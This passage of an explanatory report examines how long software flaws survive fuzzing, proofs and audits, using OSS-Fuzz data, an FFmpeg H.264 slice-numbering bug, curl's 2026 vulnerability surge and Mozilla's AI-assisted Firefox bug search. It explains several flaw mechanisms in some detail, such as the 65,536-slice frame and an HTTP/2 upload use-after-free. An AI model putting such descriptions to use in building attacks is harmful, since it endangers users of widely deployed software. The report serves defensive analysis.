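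The flaws would not obviously have been found sooner if the source code had been secret. In the RAND study, exploits for open and closed software lasted about equally long. Because OpenSSL's code was public, Mehta, who did not work on the project, could read it and find the flaw. Openness therefore lets people search for flaws, but the three cases give no reason to assume that anyone has searched a given piece of code.

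### Fuzzing, proof and design review

| Flaw | Fuzzing | Proof | Design review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Yes, with a check for bad reads or leaked data | Yes | Could have reduced the number of vulnerable sites |
| Shellshock | Only with a check for unexpected commands | Only with the right specification | Yes, once web servers used Bash |
| Log4Shell | Unlikely | Only with the right specification | Yes, with the right expertise |

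Almost any attempt to prove something about the heartbeat code would have exposed Heartbleed. C does not define what happens when a program reads outside its reserved memory, so a proof must first show that this cannot happen, and that step would have failed because the length check was missing. The obstacle was the amount of work such proofs take. Researchers have proved one OpenSSL component correct, which computes a kind of digital fingerprint called SHA-256, but the whole library is far larger. Most languages other than C and its close relatives check such reads automatically, so writing the code in almost any of them would also have prevented the flaw.

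Design reviewers might not have noticed the missing length check, but they could have asked why websites needed heartbeats at all. The heartbeat extension was mainly for DTLS, a variant of TLS encryption that runs without TCP. Ordinary web connections use TCP, which already keeps track of them. OpenSSL enabled the extension by default, and operators could disable it only by recompiling the library. If it had been off by default, most websites would have been safe from Heartbleed even before anyone discovered the flaw.

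Bash could have been proven free of memory errors and still contained the Shellshock flaw. To rule the flaw out, a proof would have needed a specification stating that reading in a function must not run any commands. A fuzzer would have needed the same rule, because Bash normally runs commands and doing so does not make it crash. After the first patch, Michał Zalewski of Google used a fuzzer on this part of Bash and found two more flaws, so fuzzers could reach the relevant code. They might have found the original flaw too if someone had set them up to check for it. A design reviewer could have started with a simpler question about who can write the text that Bash reads.

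Log4j's developers told the Cyber Safety Review Board that automated security testing would not have caught Log4Shell, although an extensive audit might have. A proof that the code met its specification would only have confirmed that lookups worked. The board concluded that a focused review by someone who understood the security risks of JNDI could have found the problem in 2013. That is probably true, but such a reviewer would have been hard to find three years before the Black Hat talk. After the talk, a reviewer needed only to search Log4j for JNDI lookups and check where the names came from.

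## FFmpeg and OSS-Fuzz: what continuous automated testing misses

In 2015 Hanno Böck used a fuzzer to rediscover Heartbleed in six hours. Google made such searches routine in December 2016 with OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source projects. One of the first projects was FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017) reported 17 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg after five months. In 2026 an AI model found another that about nine years of this testing had missed.

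### How coverage-guided fuzzing works

A video decoder rejects random bytes almost immediately, so purely random inputs would test only its first few checks. Coverage-guided fuzzers get further by recording which code each input runs and building on the inputs that reach something new. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with a pool of sample inputs, such as a few short video files.
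2. Pick an input from the pool and change it slightly, for example by flipping one bit.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record which code it runs.
4. If the program crashes or a checking tool detects an error, save the input and report a bug.
5. If there is no error but the input ran code that no earlier input had run, add it to the pool.
6. Return to step 2.

Over millions of rounds, the pool fills with inputs that get deeper and deeper into the program.

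The project's developers write harnesses, which pass the fuzzer's inputs to the code, and provide build instructions. OSS-Fuzz regularly builds the latest version, adds tools such as AddressSanitizer to catch memory errors, and runs the fuzzers on Google's machines. After a crash, it checks that the bug is new, shortens the input, and tests it on older builds to find when the bug appeared. The developers get a private report, which becomes public 30 days after a fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first.

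In 2017 OSS-Fuzz ran 10 trillion inputs a day on 47 projects. By May 2025, the date of the latest totals on its project page, it had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects.

### Five days or 324 days

In 23,907 bug reports from 316 projects, Ding and Le Goues found a median of 5 days from a bug's introduction to its detection. Some kinds took longer, such as integer overflows (12 days) and inputs that make a program run too long (32 days). *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix. Developers typically fixed a bug within 2 days of its detection, so slow repairs don't explain the difference.

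The studies used different methods to date when each bug was introduced. Ding and Le Goues used OSS-Fuzz's own dates, which require a build from before the bug. Keller and colleagues traced fixes back through the version history with the SZZ algorithm, which let them include older bugs. Of the bugs they traced, 47% had been in the code before the project joined OSS-Fuzz. The 5-day figure therefore mainly describes new bugs in code that was already being fuzzed. The 324-day figure includes the older bugs, but it depends on SZZ's uncertain dates and covers only 8,048 of the 30,947 bugs with a recorded fix.

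Continuous fuzzing finds many of a project's existing bugs early. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, nearly all of which ran one session a day. The first session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. By the 26th session the share was below 5%. It then stayed around 2.2%, even after more than 2,000 sessions, so a typical project found a new bug every six or seven weeks.

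Many of the bugs found at this steady rate probably arrived with new code, so the rate doesn't mean that old code has an endless supply. The share of code that the tests ran had just changed in 80% of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 39% of the others. Keller and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Bug reports became less frequent in 95% of projects, but in only 52% when the researchers excluded bugs that predated the fuzzing.

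### The FFmpeg flaw

Claude Mythos Preview found both the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the FFmpeg vulnerability, which is in the decoder for H.264, a very common video format. Carlini and colleagues explain that H.264 divides each frame into slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges of a block, it sometimes uses pixels from the neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. To check this, FFmpeg keeps a table with the slice number of every block.

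Each entry in the table can hold numbers up to 65,535. Before decoding a frame, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice". But the counter that numbers the slices can go higher, and nothing stops it from assigning 65,535 to a real slice, whose entries would then look the same as empty ones.

FFmpeg's slice table uses 65,535 both as a slice number and as a marker for positions that belong to no slice. Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from 0 to 65,535. When FFmpeg processes a block of the last slice at the edge of the frame, it looks up a neighbour that doesn't exist and finds 65,535 in the table. It then treats the neighbour as part of the same slice and writes outside the memory reserved for the picture.

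FFmpeg's developers introduced the ambiguous number in 2003, when they added the H.264 decoder, but it became a vulnerability only when they reorganised the code in 2010. The defect was therefore about 23 years old and the vulnerability 16. The vulnerability was not especially dangerous, since an attacker could use it to crash FFmpeg but Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to do more with the few bytes written. They found this vulnerability and several others in FFmpeg in several hundred runs of the model, which cost about $10,000 in total.

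### Why five million runs were not enough

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. A high-definition frame has about 8,000 blocks, so if the line runs once per block, only 25 seconds of ordinary video would run it that many times.

More runs of the same kind would not have helped either. Whether the line fails depends on the values the program holds at that moment, and in normal video the slice number is always far too low. A coverage-guided fuzzer isn't guided towards higher slice counts, because a frame with 10,000 slices runs the same code as a frame with 10. Common fuzzers do keep inputs that repeat a step many more times than before, but they group the counts into a few broad ranges, the highest of which is "128 or more". Beyond that, a fuzzer could reach 65,536 slices only by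 luck. Even at ten bytes per slice, the frame would take up about 650 kilobytes, and fuzzers favour small inputs because they run faster.

GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives a simpler example, a web server function that divides by 4,312 minus a number sent by the visitor. The function fails whenever the visitor sends 4,312, but a fuzzer ran it 1,910 times without a failure. If the fuzzer chose 32-bit numbers at random, it would have about one chance in two million of finding the bug in 1,910 runs, and about one in a thousand in five million runs.

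One remedy is to divide a variable's possible values into ranges and have the fuzzer treat reaching a new range like reaching new code. Doing this for every variable would produce far too many combinations, so someone has to choose which variables matter.

Other bugs are out of reach because fuzzers limit the size and running time of each input to stay fast. One in the library libxml2 requires an input of more than 2 gigabytes, but the fuzzer AFL normally limits inputs to 1 megabyte. Another, in the PDF library Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, but fuzzers usually run each input for well under a second.

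### Estimating what fuzzing has left

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, points out that ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest and want to know how many species they have missed. They use the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next observation is a new species ≈ species seen exactly once / observations so far

In fuzzing, each input is an observation, and a species can be a path through the program. If 1,000 inputs have followed 40 different paths, and 5 of those paths were followed only once, the chance that the next input follows a new path is about 5 / 1,000, or 0.5%.

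To see why this works, suppose that each input has a chance p of following a particular path. The chance that the first n inputs all miss it and the next one finds it is

p × (1 − p)^n.

The chance that exactly one of the first n inputs follows a given path is n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing this by n gives almost the same value as the first expression. Summing over all paths gives the estimate, without requiring anyone to know p for any of them.

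Böhme ran AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library:

| Fuzzing time | Inputs | Paths seen once | Chance that the next input follows a new path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 1 in 142,000 |
| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 1 in 1.3 million |

A crash from an undiscovered bug would count as something new, so these figures are also estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input reveals such a bug. AFL found no crashes in a week.

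A related formula, which estimates how many paths remain from the numbers of paths seen once and seen twice, is much less reliable. After 12 hours it estimated that about 1,430 paths remained, but AFL found only about 450 more by the end of the week. After 24 hours it estimated about 107, and AFL found around 300 more. Reliability growth models are similarly unreliable at estimating the number of remaining defects.

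The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the chance of finding each path stays the same, but a coverage-guided fuzzer gets better at reaching deep code as its pool of saved inputs grows. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) develops estimators that account for this change.

The estimate can also be far too high if the species are pieces of code, because one input can run many new pieces at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used part of a program, and the number of pieces seen once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 inputs gives an estimated probability of 10.21, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that ran at least one such piece, which is three, so their estimate is 3%. In tests on eight programs, the median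 error of their method was a fifth as large as that of the original estimate.

Even a perfect estimate would apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can generate with this harness. It also measures the combined chance of new behaviour, not the number of flaws. A thousand flaws that each affect one input in a trillion would add only one in a billion to that chance, although an attacker needs just one flaw.

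### The cost of the next bug

Someone who doubts the result of a week of fuzzing that found no bugs could use more machines. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) studied the effect of adding machines, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 programs. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but finding each additional bug in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again.

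This happens when some bugs are much rarer than others. Suppose one bug affects one input in a million, a second affects one in 10 million, a third affects one in 100 million, and so on. Testing ten times as many inputs will then reveal about one more bug. The defects in IBM's mainframe software had a similarly wide spread of failure rates.

Böhme and Falk imagine that Google finds nothing more in a month with 25,000 machines, then switches to 2.5 million and finds five new critical bugs. By their rule, an attacker would need 250 million machines to find another five. Each bug would require about 2.5 times as many machines as the one before.

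The rule is approximate. Böhme and Falk estimated results for thousands of machines by rescaling the times from smaller experiments, and their direct counts of vulnerabilities come from 25 benchmark programs. In a three-month run on libxml2, progress unexpectedly sped up partway through. The rule also assumes that the fuzzer and the harness stay the same, but a new harness can reach code that the old one could not reach on any number of machines.

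### Code that no harness reached

GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux desktops, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. It had only two active harnesses, which ran about 19% of its code. Poppler, which Ubuntu's document viewer uses for PDFs, had 16 harnesses and about 60% coverage. But the viewer also relied on a library for the old DjVu format, and OSS-Fuzz didn't test that library. A flaw in it let an attacker take over the user's computer with a malicious file.

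The share of code that fuzzing covers can also shrink without anyone noticing. Shirai and colleagues report that the amount of code fuzzing ran in the encryption library Mbed TLS stayed nearly constant while the library grew. *Raise or Check?* cites a finding that about 9.4% of OSS-Fuzz builds fail, and when a build fails, the newest code goes untested. GitHub warns that developers may treat fuzzing as a formality and assume their project is safe once it has joined OSS-Fuzz.

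OpenSSL is a harder case because it has 139 harnesses. Google had started using language models to write more of them, and in 2024 this exposed an OpenSSL flaw that was about two decades old. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google OSS-Fuzz Harnesses AI to Expose 26 Hidden Security Vulnerabilities* counts the flaw among the 26 found through this work. According to SC Media, the new harnesses reached over 370,000 additional lines of code in 272 projects.

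Harnesses can contain mistakes too. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* describes a 2026 audit of 586 OSS-Fuzz harnesses that led to 53 proposed corrections. The audit also uncovered two bugs, including a 25-year-old out-of-bounds read in OpenSSL. The same team generated 472 harnesses for libraries used in Chromium and reported 30 vulnerabilities.

### Big Sleep and other AI searches

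Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that looks for vulnerabilities by reading code and running tests. In 2024 it found a memory error in the database program SQLite before the faulty code reached an official release. OSS-Fuzz could not have found the error with its existing harness, which left out that part of SQLite. Google's researchers then ran a fuzzer themselves for 150 hours of processor time, and it found nothing. In August 2025 Google announced Big Sleep's first 20 reported vulnerabilities, some of them in FFmpeg and ImageMagick, which had both been in OSS-Fuzz for years.

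Carlini and colleagues also tested Mythos Preview on about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, running it once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points. The model produced 595 crashes in their two lowest severity categories and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Most of the crashes may be minor, but continuous fuzzing had clearly missed bugs that a different method could find.

Writing for Google, Kilian and Ingram (2026) argue in *From Finding to Fixing* that fuzzing remains necessary because AI agents raise many false alarms and cost too much to run continuously on large projects. The point about cost is plausible, but false alarms are less of a problem when the agent has to produce an input that crashes the program. Carlini and colleagues report no false alarms among the memory errors they confirmed this way. OSS-Fuzz now uses an AI agent to write patches for some of the bugs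 it finds.

### What a long clean record supports

A clean fuzzing record is most informative when the project's builds succeed and the harnesses are known to run the code in question. If such code has gone a year without a report, it probably has few easily triggered memory errors, and fuzzing would probably find a new one within days or weeks. This is an advantage over code that nobody fuzzes.

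AFL ran 973 million inputs on libjpeg-turbo in a week without a crash. If we treat the inputs as independent, which is only roughly true, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a billion similar inputs would crash it. This limit is reassuring for someone who opens a randomly damaged picture, but it doesn't apply to pictures an attacker has carefully built.

A clean fuzzing record, however long, is no evidence about code outside the harnesses. It also doesn't rule out mistakes that the checking tools don't recognise, such as a wrong result or a missing password check. How far the record can be relied on therefore depends on which code the tests ran, which errors they could detect, and how widely the important values varied. FFmpeg's tests ran the relevant line and could have detected the bad write, but almost certainly none of them included a frame with 65,536 slices.

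## curl: repeated searches of the same code

FFmpeg's long clean record came mostly from fuzzing. curl, a program and library for transferring data over networks, has also been fuzzed for years, and it has undergone static analysis, several outside audits and, since 2025, searches with a series of AI tools. Its developers estimate that the library has some thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. The results of these searches are easier to interpret than most because Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads curl, works out when each vulnerability entered the code.

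### Twenty-five years in the code

Stenberg reads through the version history to find the commit that introduced each flaw. By December 2024 the project had published 161 vulnerabilities, with a median age of 2,583 days, or just over seven years (*A twenty-five years old curl bug*, 2024, on Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se). That is more than twice the three-year median that Alexopoulos and colleagues found across 11 projects. By July 2025, twelve flaws had lasted more than twenty years (*more views on curl vulnerabilities*, 2025, daniel.haxx.se).

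Part of the reason is that curl itself is old. In *keep finding old security problems* (daniel.haxx.se, 2017), Stenberg tried to allow for this by dividing each flaw's age at discovery by the project's age at the time. The median was 49%. If programmers add flaws at a steady rate and people find too few to noticeably reduce the number of old ones, a newly found flaw is equally likely to date from any point in the project's life, and the median is 50%. So the figure gives no sign that searching had depleted the old flaws by 2017. It could also mean that the early code had more flaws to begin with.

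Dating flaws by hand is more reliable than SZZ, but not perfect. Stenberg (2022), in *CVE archeology*, corrected 11 old entries that had listed version 7.1 as the origin out of habit. The December 2024 post took its title from a flaw that was supposedly 9,039 days old, or nearly 25 years. curl's later list of vulnerabilities gives 7.76.0, from March 2021, as the first affected version, which would make the flaw less than four years old at the time of the post. The developers apparently revised the date.

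Two flaws from version 7.7, released in March 2001, have since broken the record. In March 2026 Stenberg reported on Mastodon that CVE-2026-3784 had lasted 24.97 years. In June the developers fixed CVE-2026-8932, which had lasted about three months longer. According to OSV's *CURL-CVE-2026-8932*, it was found by Joshua Rogers of Aisle, a company that searches code with AI.

CVE-2026-8932 is a mistake in how curl reuses connections. After a transfer, curl can keep the connection open and use it for the next one if the settings match. curl's check of those settings left out some for client certificates, which programs use to prove their identity to a server, so a later transfer could use the wrong identity.

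This part of the code had already received attention. The list up to February 2025 includes 13 vulnerabilities with titles about wrongly reused connections. One of them, fixed in 2016, also concerned client certificates and also dated from version 7.7. When the developers fixed it, they missed the new one, which stayed hidden for another ten years.

### The searches of 2025 and 2026

Stenberg estimates in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se) that tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI led to 200 to 300 bugfixes in the eight to ten months before May 2026. He thinks probably a dozen or more of the findings became published vulnerabilities.

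Anthropic then offered open-source projects access to Claude Mythos Preview. Stenberg never got to use the model directly, but somebody who had access scanned curl and sent a report on 6 May 2026. It covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that the documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug.

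| Date in 2026 | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Report from one Mythos Preview scan | 5 claimed, 1 confirmed |
| 24 June | Version 8.21.0 | 18 vulnerabilities fixed |
| July | Maintainers take no vulnerability reports | |
| 2 September | Version 8.22.0 | 9 fixed |
| 14 October | Version 8.23.0 | 22 announced, 1 of high severity |
| 5 November | First report from Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 claimed, 5 confirmed |

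The 18 vulnerabilities in June were a record for a single release. curl's summary lists 14 of them as low severity and four as medium. Aisle found six of them. In *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, Paganini (2026) counts the Mythos find separately from the 18, but Stenberg had planned to publish it in the same release, so it is probably one of them.

The October release fixed CVE-2026-92392, the first high-severity flaw in three years. It affects uploads to a malicious server over HTTP/2, a protocol that carries several transfers on one connection. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer. curl closes the transfer but keeps a stray reference to the memory that described it. After the application frees that memory, curl can load new data from the server into it. When curl follows the stray reference, it may run code that the server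 supplied.

According to curl's list of severe flaws, the error first appeared in version 8.12.0, released in February 2025, so it was about 20 months old when the fix came out. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it with OSS Scanner and reported it on 15 September. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the developers brought the release forward because of this flaw. Stenberg expects most attacks to cause only a crash, because the attacker needs an upload of about the right size and a particular arrangement of memory.

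Anthropic's OSS Scanner, modelled on OSS-Fuzz, repeatedly scans open-source projects that sign up and sends them the results. curl joined at the end of October. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first email claimed 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of them low and one medium. The maintainers confirmed five, all low. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

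By November Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year. In all of 2025 the project had published nine.

### What the May search had shown

A reader of the May report alone could have concluded that curl had few bugs left to find. The scan followed about 200 to 300 fixes, and Stenberg reasonably expected the remaining bugs to be harder to find.

curl's table of known flaws in each version allows a check. By mid-November people had reported 46 vulnerabilities in version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the Mythos report. The developers fixed 18 of these in June and may already have repaired some of them in the copy that was scanned. The other 28 were still in the June release, so they must have been in the scanned copy as well.

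The scan therefore found one of the 29 to 46 vulnerabilities now known, or 2% to 3%. Any flaws not yet found would make that share smaller. A search with that chance of catching each flaw independently would find none about 36% of the time, whether there are 29 or 46, so a clean report would have been unsurprising.

The scan's list of covered areas did not help locate the gaps. The list included connection reuse and all versions of HTTP, and the report recorded no memory-safety vulnerabilities, but CVE-2026-92392, a memory error in HTTP/2 uploads, had been in the code for 15 months.

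The report was more accurate about the likely severity of the remaining flaws. It described new finds as unlikely in the most heavily used parts, such as the core code for reading web addresses. Only one of the 46 known flaws is of high severity, though it is the one users would most have wanted the scan to find.

Stenberg's post about the scan says there is more to find in curl, and further reports arrived while Stenberg was drafting it. Stenberg saw no sign that Mythos Preview found problems at a notably more advanced level than earlier tools, and called the excitement about the model mainly marketing. That is fair for this one scan, but it doesn't settle what the model could do with more effort, since most of its runs on OpenBSD missed the TCP flaw too.

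### New code, more searching or different tools

The dates when the vulnerabilities were introduced rule out new code as the main explanation. curl's table lists 239 vulnerabilities, 51 more than when version 8.20.0 came out. (The announcements for the three later releases included only 49, so the developers probably added two to the table afterwards.) Of the 51, 46 were already in 8.20.0, so at most five entered the code after the May scan.

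New code matters more when considering the 2025 searches. Of the 18 flaws fixed in June, four first appeared in versions released from September 2025 onwards, when AI searches were already under way. Half of the 18 dated from May 2024 or later, and the median age of all 18 was between 2 and 3.5 years, well below curl's usual seven. The high-severity flaw was also young. But some of the October flaws were much older. curl's records show that one, in the code for TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, dated from October 2005. Another, which could leak passwords to a proxy server, dated from 2003.

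People were searching harder. In his *curl up 2026 summary* on daniel.haxx.se, written around the end of May, Stenberg writes that security reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Publishing a set of vulnerabilities also prompts new searches, because researchers give the fixes to their AI models and ask for similar mistakes.

The July pause shows how much the counts depend on this activity. Stenberg and the other maintainers stopped taking vulnerability reports for a month because they were exhausted. The next release fixed nine vulnerabilities, half as many as the one before, although most of the flaws announced in October were already in the code. Anyone who fitted a reliability growth model to those release totals would have wrongly concluded that the code had improved.

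The growth in reports can't account for the whole increase in published vulnerabilities. At twice the 2025 rate, the project would have published about nine vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. The release notes collected with daniel.haxx.se's *curl 8.22.0* list a total of 36 by 24 June. The typical report was therefore roughly four times as likely to lead to a published vulnerability as in 2025. That year, the maintainers still received many reports that language models had made up. Stenberg says that these have practically disappeared since the spring of 2026, and that every recent report involved AI in some way.

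In response to AI rewrites of curl in Rust, Stenberg attributes only 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026 to mistakes that a memory-safe language would probably prevent. Many of the other 67, such as sending a password to the wrong server, cause no crash for a fuzzer to detect, which helps explain why fuzzing had left so many to find. An AI model can look for these flaws by comparing the code with its comments, the documentation and the rules of the protocol.

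Aisle's staff and tools account for 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, the largest single contribution. One Aisle audit produced 24, of which 18 were published on the same day, apparently in the October release. The tool alone may not explain these results, because several engineers worked on curl for about a year, whereas the May report came from one scan. That scan might have missed a given flaw because the method could not recognise it or was not run for long enough.

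Introduction dates cannot distinguish between these two explanations, since an old flaw was equally available to both searches. To do that, someone would have to run different tools on the same copy of the code with equal budgets, or run one tool repeatedly and see when it stops finding anything new. OSS Scanner's repeated scans could come close to the second test, but Anthropic does not appear to disclose exactly which model the scanner uses or how often it rescans, so a change in the results could also come from a change of model.

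### What counts as a vulnerability

Stenberg thinks the large number of findings makes curl look worse than it is. Most are minor. AI tools try strange combinations of options that real programs are unlikely to use, and they report problems that no user has ever run into. But Stenberg argues that ignoring AI reports would betray curl's users, because the reports usually describe real errors.

The severity ratings support the first point. The developers rated 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities published in 2022 medium and the rest low. In June 2026 they rated only four of the 18 medium.

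The lack of trouble for users is weaker evidence, since apparently none had run into CVE-2026-92392 either. Stenberg argues more convincingly that an attacker can't exploit a combination of options that no application uses. That holds if no application uses the combination, but this is hard to confirm for a library used by countless programs. daniel.haxx.se's *a CVE dispute* (2026) concedes that the maintainers don't know how people use curl, and gives this as a reason to rate flaws without considering particular uses.

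The same post describes a real flaw that never entered the statistics. A website's certificate can cover every name ending in ".example.com". curl wrongly accepted such a certificate for the name ".example.com" itself, with nothing before the dot. The internet's normal address system does not allow that name, so an attack would generally require someone to have tampered with the victim's computer first. The developers fixed the error in December 2025 but judged it "lower than LOW" and gave it no CVE number. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which handles such disputes and sided with the developers in June 2026.

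curl's developers can make these decisions because the project assigns its own CVE numbers. Their main reason for restraint is that every number creates work for security teams all over the world, who have to check and update their copies. They can't reject minor vulnerabilities altogether, since the finder can appeal. But in the autumn of 2026, overwhelmed by reports, they began to raise the bar for a low-severity vulnerability.

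The rule could have greatly lowered the November count of vulnerabilities. The maintainers classed 80% of OSS Scanner's findings as ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year. At the earlier rate, about 19 of the 45 findings would have been ordinary bugs instead of 36. If the other 17 had all counted as vulnerabilities, the total would have been 22 instead of five. That is an upper limit, because OSS Scanner's findings may have been more trivial than the average report. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the findings and how much from the rule. Under either rule, 41 of the 45 findings identified something that needed fixing.

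Ratings differ even more between organisations. CVE-2026-10536 is a memory error that requires an option almost nobody uses, and curl rates it low for that reason (*CVE-2026-10536*). INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the same flaw as critical, with a score of 9.8 out of 10 (*CVE-2026-10536*, 2026). The Spanish catalogue therefore contains at least one critical curl flaw for 2026, while curl's own contains none since 2013.

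A stricter rule would also change curl's recorded vulnerability lifetimes. The 25-year-old CVE-2026-8932 is a low-severity flaw, so under a somewhat stricter rule the maintainers could have classed it as an ordinary bug and left it out. If the project publishes fewer vulnerabilities in 2027, the code may have improved, or the maintainers may have classed more of the same kind of finding as bugs.

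## Firefox, PHP and server firmware: old flaws found by AI in 2026

Firefox has millions of lines of code, compared with the 178,000 covered by the May scan of curl. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. Later that year, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, and in EDK II, the code on which most server firmware is based. All three projects had already been audited or extensively fuzzed.

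### Mozilla's search of Firefox

Mozilla had tried language models as code reviewers before, but models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms to be useful on a large scale. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, this changed once models could test their own suspicions. The process works roughly like this:

1. Engineers choose a file or function that deserves attention, partly with the help of automated signals.
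2. A program tells an AI model that this code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug.
3. The model proposes a flaw, writes a test that should trigger it, and runs the test.
4. If the test fails to expose an error, the model drops the idea or revises it. If it succeeds, the program checks whether the bug is already known.
5. Engineers assess the new bugs, then write and review patches.

Many copies of the model work at once, each on its own file.

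The first search, in February 2026, used Claude Opus 4.6 and covered nearly 6,000 files. Of its 112 reports, 22 turned out to be security bugs, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. Mozilla later switched to Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 security bugs the model had found.

Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Mozilla bases its ratings on the kind of crash and generally doesn't build exploits, so a high rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown how to attack users with the bug. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker usually has to combine several bugs.

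In total, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April:

| How people found the bugs | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same process | about 37 |
| Mozilla's other methods, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The monthly total had been between 20 and 30 throughout 2025, and between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026. Without the flaws found by Mozilla's AI process, April's total was 78 (the last two rows of the table), about three times a typical month in 2025. Some of the outside reporters probably used AI too.

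### Old bugs and few CVE numbers

Mozilla published 12 of the bug reports early. One describes a 15-year-old bug in the code for the `<legend>` element, which labels a group of form fields. The bug appears only when rare conditions in distant parts of the browser coincide. Another report describes a 20-year-old bug in Firefox's code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents, that could make the browser keep using memory after releasing it. In a third bug, similar to the FFmpeg flaw, a table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow a field too small to hold the count. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years.

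Mozilla calls its choice of reports somewhat arbitrary and gives ages for only these two bugs, so the examples don't show how old the 271 bugs typically were.

The official advisory for Firefox 150 lists only 41 CVE entries, as The Next Web points out. That is far below the figure of 271, mostly because Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself, whether by AI or by fuzzing, under shared CVE numbers. Three of the entries cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs, or 316 in total, including some that Mythos Preview didn't find. Anthropic's researchers had earlier reported three other bugs to Mozilla from outside, and each of those got its own number.

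A study that counts CVE entries would therefore record 316 Firefox bugs as three vulnerabilities. The curl maintainers give each bug they judge serious enough its own entry, so the two projects' CVE totals aren't comparable.

### Whether the defects are finite

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that the browser's defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Any program has a finite number of defects at a given moment, so the claim matters only if AI tools can detect nearly all of them and developers can remove them faster than they add new ones.

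Monthly counts could test this, but Mozilla published its figures about two weeks after announcing the 271 bugs, so they end with the peak in April. A peak fits a nearly exhausted supply of bugs, but it also fits a huge one. Mozilla's AI process accounted for roughly 350 of the April fixes. Suppose that Firefox had 700 such bugs and the process found half of those remaining each month, or that it had 7,000 and the process found 5%:

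| Month | Found if there were 700 | Found if there were 7,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 350 |
| 2 | 175 | 333 |
| 3 | 88 | 316 |

The two cases have the same figure for the first month, but their figures for the third month differ by more than a factor of three. The comparison is valid only if Mozilla keeps searching equally hard with the same model.

A new model can find bugs that an earlier one missed. The February search found 22 security bugs, and Mythos Preview found 271 within about two months. Most of the 271 must already have been in the code in February, so a low count from the first model would not have shown that few bugs remained. Mozilla doesn't claim to have found them all, and says only that it is pleased with the trend.

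Programmers keep changing Firefox, so it will always have some hidden bugs. In the long run, the number of hidden bugs equals the number introduced per year times the average number of years they stay hidden. If programmers introduce 300 security bugs a year and these stay hidden for four years on average, about 1,200 are hidden at any time. If the average were one month, there would be 25. A more realistic version of Holley's hope is that Firefox will always have a few new bugs but hardly any old ones. Mozilla plans to scan each change as developers submit it, which should help.

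Better design can also make bugs harmless before anyone finds them. In recent years outside researchers had repeatedly escaped from Firefox's sandbox, which isolates the code that displays web pages, by tampering with certain shared objects. Mozilla responded by making those objects unchangeable by default. The logs of the AI search contain many attempts to use the same method, and this change blocked all of them.

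### Two flaws in PHP

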